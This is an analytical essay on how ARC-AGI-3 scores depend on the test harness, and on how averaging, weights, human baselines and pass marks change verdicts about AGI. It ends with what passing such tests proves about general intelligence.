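When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Every model got the same short prompt ("You are playing a game. Your goal is to win") and no tools. ARC Prize refused to count harnesses built for the benchmark, and it had some evidence for this policy. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, and then tried them on the rest. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. The harness presumably contained a strategy that suited the first game but not the second, so the 97.1% was partly due to the people who thought of the strategy.

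ARC Prize also examined the models' recorded reasoning to find out why they failed. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its staff wrote out a strategy for each public game and had AI agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy. This analysis led OpenAI to examine its own models' attempts, and OpenAI attributed much of the failure to the harness.

Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol reason privately before they reply. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness deleted this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

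In July OpenAI ran Sol with the reasoning kept and with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It published a score only for the two changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each helped.

François Chollet largely accepted the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any API customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

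The headline of that article compares scores from two different sets of games. Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% is an official score, which means it comes from the semi-private games. Neither score converts easily into the other. The launch paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, whereas ARC Prize's testing policy now describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

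### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra keep the hidden reasoning between requests and compact the history. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

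| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

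The adapter gave a higher score for less money at every setting. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter than at maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize's policy is one run per setting, so the small differences between the adapter scores mean little.

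The bottom row complicates OpenAI's explanation. If the setting really switches off private reasoning, the adapter has hardly any to keep, so most of the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from how the adapter handles the history. Astra also did better in the standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, which is odd. Perhaps, with private reasoning off, the model wrote its working in the visible reply and could keep it as notes. ARC Prize doesn't discuss this.

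In the standard harness, Astra must have left roughly half of its semi-private runs unfinished. Six settings and 55 semi-private games make 330 runs in each harness, and Astra's adapter scores are so high that it must have finished nearly all of its runs there. Yet ARC Prize counted only 167 cases, even with the public games included, in which Astra solved the same game at the same setting in both harnesses. The gap between its scores therefore did not come from a small handicap magnified by the scoring formula. That could happen in principle because the formula squares efficiency, so a system that finished every level but used 26% more actions than the baseline would score 63%.

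Many news outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the mistake, which TNW had made too. Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's from the adapter, so the gap between them includes the effect of the new harness as well as that of the new model. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize's *Results* gives no adapter score for Sol, so the improvement with the adapter is unknown. That page also lists Sol's 7.78% in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, so readers could easily repeat the mistake.

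### A hidden ability or a joint result

On the intrinsic view, the standard harness hid an ability that Astra had. A person who forgot all their thoughts after every move, and had only a list of past moves and a few notes to go on, would play badly, but nobody would conclude that they were bad at learning games. The adapter contains no facts about the games, so Astra must have worked out the rules itself. The adapter also helped on semi-private games, which nobody had used to design it, whereas the Duke harness worked only where its strategy happened to fit.

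The frame-dependent reply is that Astra has no score on its own. A language model turns an input into an output, and other software has to decide what goes into the next input. The standard harness does this too, by turning the coloured grid into text, supplying the prompt and passing on the notes. A person with amnesia has lost something that people normally have, but it's unclear what a model's normal condition would be. OpenAI would answer that it is the condition in which the company trained the model and customers use it. But someone else could train the same kind of model to work without retained reasoning.

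The format of the input may also matter. ARC Prize took the 97.1% score with the Duke harness as clear evidence that models could perceive the grids well enough, but *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines scores on the benchmark. If so, a harness that presented the grids in a better form could raise scores further, which could be read either as revealing more of the model's ability or as adding to it.

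### Testing models and testing systems

ARC Prize responded by publishing both scores, because it thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it.

ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. This view has some merit, because deciding what to write down is a useful skill. Astra was good at it, and one of its notes, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the player's position, that it was carrying nothing, and its direction. But identical conditions can still favour some models, just as a handwritten exam is harder for people who have always typed. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning probably loses more in the standard harness than one trained to put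 everything in its replies.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems for several reasons. Developers often don't disclose how their products work, and the parts may be impossible to separate. Even if testers could isolate the model, its score would be a poor guide to the product people use. Human brains also consist of different systems working together, and nobody tests those systems separately to decide how intelligent a person is.

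The line between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model reason step by step. Outsiders first applied the technique to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into the model o1. ARC Prize expects the best ideas from today's harnesses to be built into models too, so a future model's score may partly reflect techniques that now count as part of the harness.

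Burnell and colleagues compare a model in a better harness to a person with a calculator. The comparison fits Astra's adapter poorly, because the adapter mostly gives the model back its own earlier work. It fits better with PRO-LONG, a harness in which Astra could write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help. ARC Prize also released an extreme example of a harness as a warning. It replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on the public games with no intelligence from the model.

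Under Burnell and colleagues' rule, people and machines should have the same tools. Human players can remember what they were thinking a minute ago but can't run code, so a fair comparison should let the model remember its earlier thinking but not run code. By this rule, the adapter is closer to the human test than the standard harness is. ARC Prize also aims in its testing policy to use the same procedure for all test-takers, "whether AI or human", which seems to favour the adapter too. The match is only rough, since a model may be able to keep an exact record of positions that a person would half forget.

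### Who decides which conditions are suitable

*What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, proposes roughly that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". For example, a model that doesn't play chess when asked for a poem may still be able to play chess. On this account, one failure in one harness doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability, and a model can have a capability that nobody has yet seen it use.

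But everything does better in some conditions than in others, so the definition has to specify suitable conditions. Philosophers have met the same problem with simpler properties such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it won't break when dropped. A sturdy iron pot wired to a bomb will shatter when someone taps it, but it isn't fragile. On the intrinsic view, the first ARC-AGI-3 harness masked an ability the model had, as the foam masks the glass's fragility. The harness that replays human moves is clearly like the bomb, because it produces a score that doesn't reflect the model's ability. It is harder to say whether a harness that lets a model write code reveals an ability the model has or supplies one it lacks.

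Each party that could decide which test conditions are suitable has a weakness. OpenAI knows how it trained its models, but it profits from high scores. ARC Prize can test every model under the same conditions, but its choice of harness seems to have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage until July. A customer cares about the conditions in its own business, which may not apply to other businesses.

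Whoever decides which test conditions are suitable should do so before seeing the scores. If "suitable" meant whichever conditions gave the best result, no failure could count as evidence that a model lacked an ability. Chollet's rule meets this requirement, because anyone can check whether a setting was made for the benchmark and whether all customers can use it. But the rule doesn't set a budget. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, yet every Astra run cost more. The budget matters because a capability that appears only at $342 a game is not much use to someone who has only $13 to spend.

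### Do scores converge as set-ups improve?

Comparing a model's scores as harnesses improve can help show whether a score belongs to the model. If the score rises and then settles at the same level in every good set-up, that level is plausibly the model's own ability, and the lower scores look like measurement error. If each new harness gives a different score and a different ranking, the intrinsic view is harder to defend.

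*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) provides some later evidence by reporting standard-harness scores for three newer models, which can be compared with the models' best official scores.

| Model | Standard harness | Best official score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

These four models' scores span 31 points in the standard harness but only 2.5 points in the other column. No score can exceed 100%, so any models that are good enough at these games will bunch together near the top, whatever their differences elsewhere. The order also changes, with Claude Fable 5.2 first in the standard harness and third in the other column, although the gaps there are too small to mean much. Less capable models remain far apart in their official scores: Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 72.4%, Grok 4.7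 has 10.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 has 2.8%.

Older models have also gained a great deal from harnesses with coding tools. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, a harness in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95%, compared with its official score of 30.2%. The model searched logs of its past moves and wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

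Sol has scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% on the public games without any change to the model. It may have been able to play at the highest of these levels all along, in which case OpenAI's July harness also hid most of its ability. But Schema gives the model a method, devised by people, for approaching unknown games. Zeng and colleagues also used a higher reasoning effort to rerun games on which Sol had scored below 80, and kept the better result. They tested Sol on the public games, which anyone can study while building a harness.

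Tools alone don't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a May 2026 run of OpenClaw, an agent program that ARC Prize adapted to play the games. It had memory and could run code, but scored only 5.2%. A high score also doesn't require one of the leading commercial models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and the winning systems in that competition can all run offline. That score is higher than Astra's in the standard harness, though on a different set of games.

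A better experiment would run several models in several harnesses, on private games hard enough that no model reaches 100%. The testers would finalize the harnesses in advance and include some built for other purposes. They could then separately measure how much scores depend on the model, the harness, and particular pairings of the two. If better harnesses raised every model's score without changing the models' order, the ranking would be a property of the models, even if the exact scores still depended on the harness. If particular pairings had strong effects, there would be no single ranking. The developers' own adapters would be hard to include, because testers can't put Claude into a harness that depends on OpenAI's hidden reasoning format. Harnesses like Schema, which has already run both Claude and GPT models, don't have this problem.

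## How human baselines, weights and pass marks change the verdict

Even if testers agree on a harness and nobody disputes the scores, they still have to decide how to combine the scores, which people to compare them with, and where to set the pass mark. Unless each choice has one right answer, the verdict depends on the testers' choices as well as on the system. GPT-5's ten domain scores and the human data behind ARC-AGI-3 show how changing one choice can change the verdict while the data stay the same.

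### Different averages of the same ten scores

*A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 domain scores of 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 percent, with the zero for long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean is 57 percent. Averaging lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so someone who thinks a mind is only as good as its weakest part would judge GPT-5 by the zero instead.

Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* connects these two positions with a family of averages:

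M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

The s's are the n domain scores, and the exponent p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores) in the limit as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. Low scores pull the result down more as p falls, and the result approaches the lowest score as p goes to minus infinity. A system with scores of 90 and 10 has an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18.

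For a single overall figure, Fourati averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Halfway (p = 0.5) | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Overall measure | 7% | 24% |

(The 58% is the total first published for GPT-5, which is now 57%.)

Fourati argues that abilities depend on each other, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs lasting storage, and that the weakest component often limits a complex machine. This is reasonable for abilities that work together, but it doesn't imply any particular value of p. Fourati chose the range from −1 to 1 for p because lower values push the scores of uneven profiles towards zero, while serious weaknesses are hard to see at p = 1. Averaging over p from 0 to 1 instead would give GPT-5 about 45%.

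Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support for the measure, because the 24% is progress towards the level of a well-educated adult, while the ARC-AGI-2 scores are shares of a set of puzzles.

### A number in place of the zero

Multiplying anything by zero gives zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, not 16. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a tiny positive number, a floor. The result depends heavily on which number it is:

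| Floor, in points out of 100 | GPT-5's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39 |
| 0.0001 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 10 |

The paper gives a floor of 0.000001 and scores from 0 to 100, which would make the geometric mean about 10%. The published 16% fits a floor of 0.0001 points, which is 0.000001 on the 0-to-1 scale used in the paper's appendix. The overall measure also depends on the floor. With the current domain scores, it is about 23% with a floor of 0.0001 points and 36% with a floor of 1 point.

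Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect. But the published domain scores move in steps of 10, so true scores of 0.0001 and 1 would look the same. Raising the floor from 0.0001 to 1 therefore lifts GPT-5's score from 15 to 39 without any new evidence about GPT-5. The choice of floor can even reverse a ranking. An imaginary system that scored 30 in every domain would have a geometric mean of 30, which is higher than GPT-5's score with a floor of 0.0001 and lower with a floor of 1.

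The choice of average matters less once every score is well above zero. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how models handle long texts, combines three category scores with a harmonic mean. Using the arithmetic or geometric mean instead moved none of the 26 models by more than three places in the ranking, but the scores changed much more. A model with 90, 90 and 30 has an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper misprints this as 50.6). So the choice of average may hardly affect the ranking but still decide whether a model passes a fixed mark.

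### Weights, and where one domain ends

Hendrycks and colleagues give every domain 10% of the total "to prioritize breadth". That goal justifies keeping any one domain from dominating, but it doesn't require weights of exactly 10%. If each weight could range from 5% to 15%, GPT-5's total could be anywhere from 44 to 71.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights because they count different kinds of failure the same. Scoring 90% for knowledge and 0% for speed earns a system as many points as scoring 90% for speed and 0% for memory storage. The first system is slow, but the second can't retain anything new from one session to the next, and Reynolds thinks it lacks part of what general intelligence is. Many people would accept this argument, but it depends on a view of what intelligence is. Someone who wants a machine to answer questions from a fixed body of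 knowledge could reasonably give memory storage less weight.

Weights also depend on how the list is divided. *A Definition of AGI* counts storing memories and retrieving them as two domains, while Burnell and colleagues put both under memory. If GPT-5's 0 for storage and 40 for retrieval became a single memory score of 20, its arithmetic mean over nine domains would rise from 57 to 61, its lowest score from 0 to 20, and its geometric mean from 15 to 54. Splitting domains has the opposite effect. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero for adapting to feedback, one of the five abilities in that domain. When Fourati takes a geometric mean within the domain, the 70% falls to 19% with the original weights and 5% with equal ones. The choice of what to count as one part therefore needs more justification under a rule that penalizes the weakest part than under a simple average.

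Aguilera Briones makes a similar distinction. *A Definition of AGI* takes its domains from a psychological theory that its proponents can't revise, which gives the definition some stability, but they can choose the weights and how to add up the scores.

Developers can also exploit simple averages. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) works out how to take first place on a benchmark that uses one with the least effort. A developer who trails the leader by an average of 3 points over ten tests needs 30 extra points in total to catch up. The developer would start with the tests where training adds the most points and could ignore the hardest ones. If the lowest score decided the ranking, the developer would have to work on the weakest ability.

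### Which people to compare with

"Human level" could refer to a well-educated person, a typical member of the public or the best expert available. *A Definition of AGI* uses an imagined well-educated adult, whose abilities Hendrycks and colleagues have to specify item by item. Burnell and colleagues prefer to sample real people. They limit the sample to adults with an upper secondary education because real situations call for knowledge people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling.

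*TasteVal* (2026) is at the other extreme. It tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments in AI research. *TasteVal* recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. At least two researchers attempted each task, with the same computing budget as the AI and the same AI programmer to carry out their plans. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

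Using the best attempt as the baseline makes it depend on how many people try. If experts' scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the better of two would average 67 and the best of ten would average 91. A tester could make an AI look worse just by hiring more experts. Burnell and colleagues give a related reason for preferring the 99th percentile to the top score in their sample, which is that it is hard to put a margin of error on a maximum.

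| Comparison group | What can move the standard while the AI stays the same |
|---|---|
| A well-educated adult | The tester's idea of what such a person can do |
| A sample with upper secondary education | Changes in schooling, or in who gets it |
| The median player who finished (ARC-AGI-3) | The difficulty of the level, which decides who finishes |
| The best expert attempt (*TasteVal*) | The number of experts |

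### What human level means on ARC-AGI-3

According to ARC Prize, people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games. That can be correct even if the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, as OpenAI estimates from the published records.

ARC Prize brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. *ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of 414 candidate games, 135 of which made up the final benchmark. The games were therefore selected to be "solvable by humans", in the sense that some people can finish each one, though one person may not be able to finish them all.

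People completely solved the public games in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%), based on adding up the table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another, bp35.

The baseline median leaves out players who didn't complete the level. Only two people completed the last level of bp35, and under ARC Prize's rule for even numbers, the slower player's result is the baseline. A system that matches it has done better than the 12 players who didn't complete the level. The standard therefore tends to be strictest on the hardest levels, which also carry the most weight in the score.

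The average of 48% probably understates what the testers could do. They received a fixed fee plus $5 for each game they solved, so they might earn more by abandoning a hard game and trying an easier one. A few did this so quickly that ARC Prize discarded their sessions. Among the attempts it kept, the median unsuccessful one lasted about six minutes, although players had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop, so many people seem to have given up before their time ran out.

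The scale therefore has two human levels, and a system that scored 60% on the public games would be above one and well below the other. GPT-6 Astra clears both with the Provider Adapter harness. According to ARC Prize, at its highest reasoning effort it needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. With the standard harness it scored 62.7%, which is below ARC Prize's baseline. That score doesn't show whether Astra beat the average tester, because the tester's 48% comes from the public games and Astra's score comes from the semi-private ones.

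ARC Prize has also changed the baseline. Until April 2026 it was the second-best player's action count on each level, which depended too much on luck. In at least one level, an early choice that a player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution. Suppose five players finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 36 and 50 actions. The old baseline was 24 and the new one is 30. The formula squares the ratio of the baseline to the system's action count, so a system that takes 30 actions would have scored 64% under the old rule and now scores 100%. The change, together with a higher cap on level scores, added only about half a percentage point to the scores of people and AI. Models at the time scored below 1%, so the effect on a strong system could be larger.

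### How good the human data are

ARC Prize's study is large for the field. Only about a third of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared models with people. Researchers who do collect human results often use whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online workers. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of such baselines that found small samples, missing margins of error, and people and models answering different questions.

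A single paper can use "human" in several senses. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for visual games and puzzles, takes its human results from several studies. One is ARC Prize's, another used 106 people recruited online, who got two minutes per game, and a third used 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. For one comparison, the researchers could choose between a novice and an expert who had studied the rules and practised, and they used the novice as the reference.

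Human participants also sometimes have help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) took its human baseline from 424 people, who could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. This baseline suits a study of what people and AI achieve together, because people now work with these tools. It would be a poor measure of human ability to compare with a machine's, since part of the human score may come from AI.

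Better reporting would solve some of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took the human test, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. It also asks developers to report any important differences between the human and AI tests, and to explain why if they have no human baseline.

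Romero and colleagues have a more ambitious aim: to compare every AI system with the whole world's population. They take questions with known human results from school and reasoning tests. They then give a language model a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and ask it to estimate what share of all living people would succeed. The model has to allow for factors such as age, schooling and forgetting.

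Nobody can test a random sample of humanity to check these estimates, so the researchers gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning questions, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup. On international school tests in mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The adjustment seems to have made things worse on those tests, since the estimates correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' own results correlated with them at about 0.83.

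The study does show how misleading an uncalibrated scale can be. Zhou and colleagues rate questions on 18 scales, and assumed that each step up in level makes success about ten times rarer among people. Romero and colleagues estimate that the true factor is about 5 for knowledge and 32 for the volume of material in a question. Going up three levels would then make success about 130 times rarer on the knowledge scale and more than 30,000 times rarer on the volume scale. A model at level 3 on both would be far more exceptional, compared with people, on volume than on knowledge.

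### Where to put the pass mark

*A Definition of AGI* requires a total score of 100%. No domain can score more than 100, so a system passes only with full marks in all ten, whichever average is used and however the domains are weighted, provided each has some weight. The choice of average and weights does affect how close other systems are to passing, and it can change the verdict if the pass mark is lower. Khoja's forecast, for example, is about a score above 95. A system with nine perfect scores and 60 for memory storage would exceed 95 with an arithmetic mean (96) but not with a harmonic mean (94).

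Burnell and colleagues set two marks, the median and the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, but don't call a system an AGI for reaching either. Few people are above the median in everything. If scores followed bell curves and any two faculties correlated at 0.5, about one person in 11 in the sample would be above the median in all ten. The rest would fall short, although nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. On the same assumptions, roughly one person in 100,000 would reach the 99th percentile in all ten.

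A system can fail a standard that requires it to match the human median in every area and still be more able overall than most individuals. That isn't necessarily a fault in the standard, because the median is a convenient measure of how good people usually are, and a machine meant to stand in for many different people may need to reach it in every area.

Rules that require success in every area are also sensitive to chance. Suppose a system is a little above the median in all ten faculties, but each test has a 10% chance of placing it below. If the errors are independent, the system will pass all ten only 35% of the time. Testers can reduce this risk by using more questions and more human participants. ARC Prize's ten or so players per game are enough to estimate a rough median but far too few to locate a 99th percentile.

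ARC Prize has described its pass mark in two ways. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, a system beats the benchmark if it matches human efficiency on average across the private games. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a score of 100% means that a system has matched the median on every level of every game. The formula fits the first description better, because extra efficiency on some levels can make up for a poor result on another. Astra's run at maximum effort fell short of the stricter description, since it needed fewer actions than the baseline on only 96% of levels.

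### Choices that a purpose can settle

The purpose of a test can often settle which people to compare the system with. An employer deciding whether to replace bookkeepers should compare it with working bookkeepers who have their usual software. A government worried that AI will give people dangerous new abilities should test whether the system exceeds the best experts and whether it lets novices do what only experts could. Someone testing the claim that a machine has the abilities of an ordinary human mind should compare it with a broad sample of adults, and the best of 24 researchers is irrelevant.

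Purpose can also determine how to combine scores. Suppose a system succeeds 90%, 90% and 30% of the time at three kinds of step. If every job needs one step of each kind, and failures are independent, the system completes about 24% of jobs, so multiplying the scores is correct. If each job needs only one kind of step, and the three kinds are equally common, it completes 70%, so averaging is correct. In the first case, a zero for any kind of step means the system completes no jobs, so there is no reason to replace the zero with a floor.

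Other choices have no such backing. No use of an AI system depends on whether GPT-5's zero is replaced with 1 or 0.0001, or on averaging over p from −1 to 1. ARC Prize squares its efficiency ratio so that slow solutions earn little credit, which is a good reason for a penalty but not for the exponent 2. Equal domain weights are a sensible convention for someone with no particular use in mind, but for that reason they can't show that a system is 57% of the way to any particular goal.

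Weights and floors can change which of two systems ranks higher. Romero and colleagues defend conventions by comparing them with units of length, arguing that one could take the average human foot as a unit and measure anything with it, even though the choice is arbitrary. But switching from feet to metres never changes which of two tables is longer, so the comparison doesn't hold for weights and floors.

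GPT-5 fails under any rule that requires a human level of memory storage (the ability to retain new information), whether the comparison is with a graduate or the median adult. It would pass only if half marks were enough or if memory storage didn't count. Hendrycks and colleagues published the ten scores as well as the total, so readers can apply a different rule and see whether the verdict changes.

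## What passing a test proves, and the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

A system that passes an AGI test has met the standard set by the testers' choice of tasks, harness, human baseline and pass mark. People who announce AGI usually also mean that the system would do well at a great many things nobody tested. How much a pass supports this wider claim depends on how often a system without general ability would pass too.

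### How much a pass should change someone's mind

If 100 systems have general ability and 100 don't, and 95% of the general systems and 5% of the others pass a test, then 95 of the 100 systems that pass are general. Someone who thought a system was as likely to be general as not should therefore put the probability that it is general at 95% once it passes.

Now suppose developers train the other systems specifically for this test, and 60 of those 100 pass. There are 155 passes, 95 of them still from general systems, so a pass raises the probability only to 61%. The questions and the pass mark haven't changed. By Bayes' rule,

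odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | general) ÷ P(pass | not general)

The ratio on the right is 19 without the special training and about 1.6 with it.

The starting odds also matter. A sceptic who gave the system a 10% chance of being general should raise that to 68% after a pass if nobody trained for the test, but only to 15% if the others did. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same pass and still disagree about whether the system is general.

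A failure can still be informative when a pass no longer is. With the special training, 5 of the general systems and 40 of the others fail, so a failure lowers the probability that a system is general from 50% to 11%. This assumes that general systems rarely fail for irrelevant reasons. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns of errors in both directions. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to nonverbal cues. Other test-takers look stupid only because they don't know the procedure or can't perceive the material. The first ARC-AGI-3 harness, which deleted a model's reasoning after every move, probably caused errors of this second kind.

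Reporting the best of several attempts also weakens a pass as evidence. If a system without general ability has a 5% chance of passing on each independent attempt, it has a 26% chance of passing at least once in six. A pass in six attempts therefore raises a 50% probability of general ability to 79%, compared with 95% for a pass on a single attempt. Passing different tests is stronger evidence because the likelihood ratios multiply. Passing five independent tests, each with a ratio of 1.6, raises a 50% probability to 91%. If one kind of training gets a system through all five, the last four passes add almost no evidence.

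Nobody knows the real percentages for any test of AGI. To measure them, researchers would need a group of machines already known to be general. The only undisputed examples of general intelligence are people, and they completed the public ARC-AGI-3 games in 42% of attempts. Evidence of construct validity would help estimate the other percentage, how often systems without the ability pass anyway, but Bean and colleagues found that only about half of benchmark articles offer any. Researchers would also have to define "general" first, and no test result can supply that definition.

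### The Turing test and the ARC puzzles

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should try to pass as human in a text conversation. Johnson reports in an article for the University of California that researchers at its San Diego campus ran such a test in March 2025. The judges identified OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

A machine can't be more human than people are, so a score that high must partly reflect the judges' expectations of how a person writes. Developers also train language models to continue text that people wrote, which is close to the test itself and raises the chance of a pass without general ability, as in the 61% example. A conversation can also leave many abilities untested. GPT-5, released later the same year, scored zero for long-term memory storage in *A Definition of AGI*, a failing that a tester would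 notice only by coming back another day.

The ARC-AGI series offers a cleaner case, because the same models took successive tests. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder rules. OpenAI published these scores at the launch of GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
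|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.9% |

Anyone who treated a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-2 as proof of AGI would have had to call Sol and Opus 5 AGIs just before both failed at the games in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles provide all the relevant information, whereas a player of the ARC-AGI-3 games has to find it and work out the goal. Skill at the puzzles evidently didn't guarantee skill at the games.

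The contrast is less stark than it looks in the table, because Sol and Astra used different harnesses, and Sol did far better with other ones. So ARC-AGI-3 exposed a weakness that ARC-AGI-2 had not, but part of that weakness came from the test set-up.

### When moving the goalposts is fair

Musser writes that after machines won at chess and Go and learned to chat, the field redrew the boundary each time to keep machines and people apart. If every ability stops counting as soon as a machine acquires it, no machine can ever qualify.

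The usual reply is that each success revealed a weakness in the test. People who play chess well can do many other things, so chess looked like a good sign of general ability. Then Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching through huge numbers of positions, but it could do nothing else. This showed that a narrow system could pass, so observers were right to trust the test less.

That reply works only when there is separate evidence that the winner lacks general ability. There was plenty of such evidence for Deep Blue. But someone who discounts a pass merely because a machine achieved it would discount every pass, so evidence could no longer change their view.

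It also helps to compare reactions to a result with what people said before it. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that top scores would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so its caution about Astra isn't a change of position. Its tests have changed, but the idea behind them, that intelligence is efficient learning, goes back to Chollet's 2019 paper. ARC Prize was wrong, though, to expect that AI would still need more actions than people even in games it could solve. Astra needed about half as many, and ARC Prize reported this as a failed prediction.

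It describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. On this view, new tests are legitimate as long as designers can find things that people learn easily and machines don't. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thinks such things remain. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he says he is confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but he gives no example.

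ARC Prize's plans for its next benchmark could make it harder to measure the gap between machines and ordinary human ability. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Few people could improve an AI system, and a test that most humans would fail can't measure that gap, though it may still be worth having.

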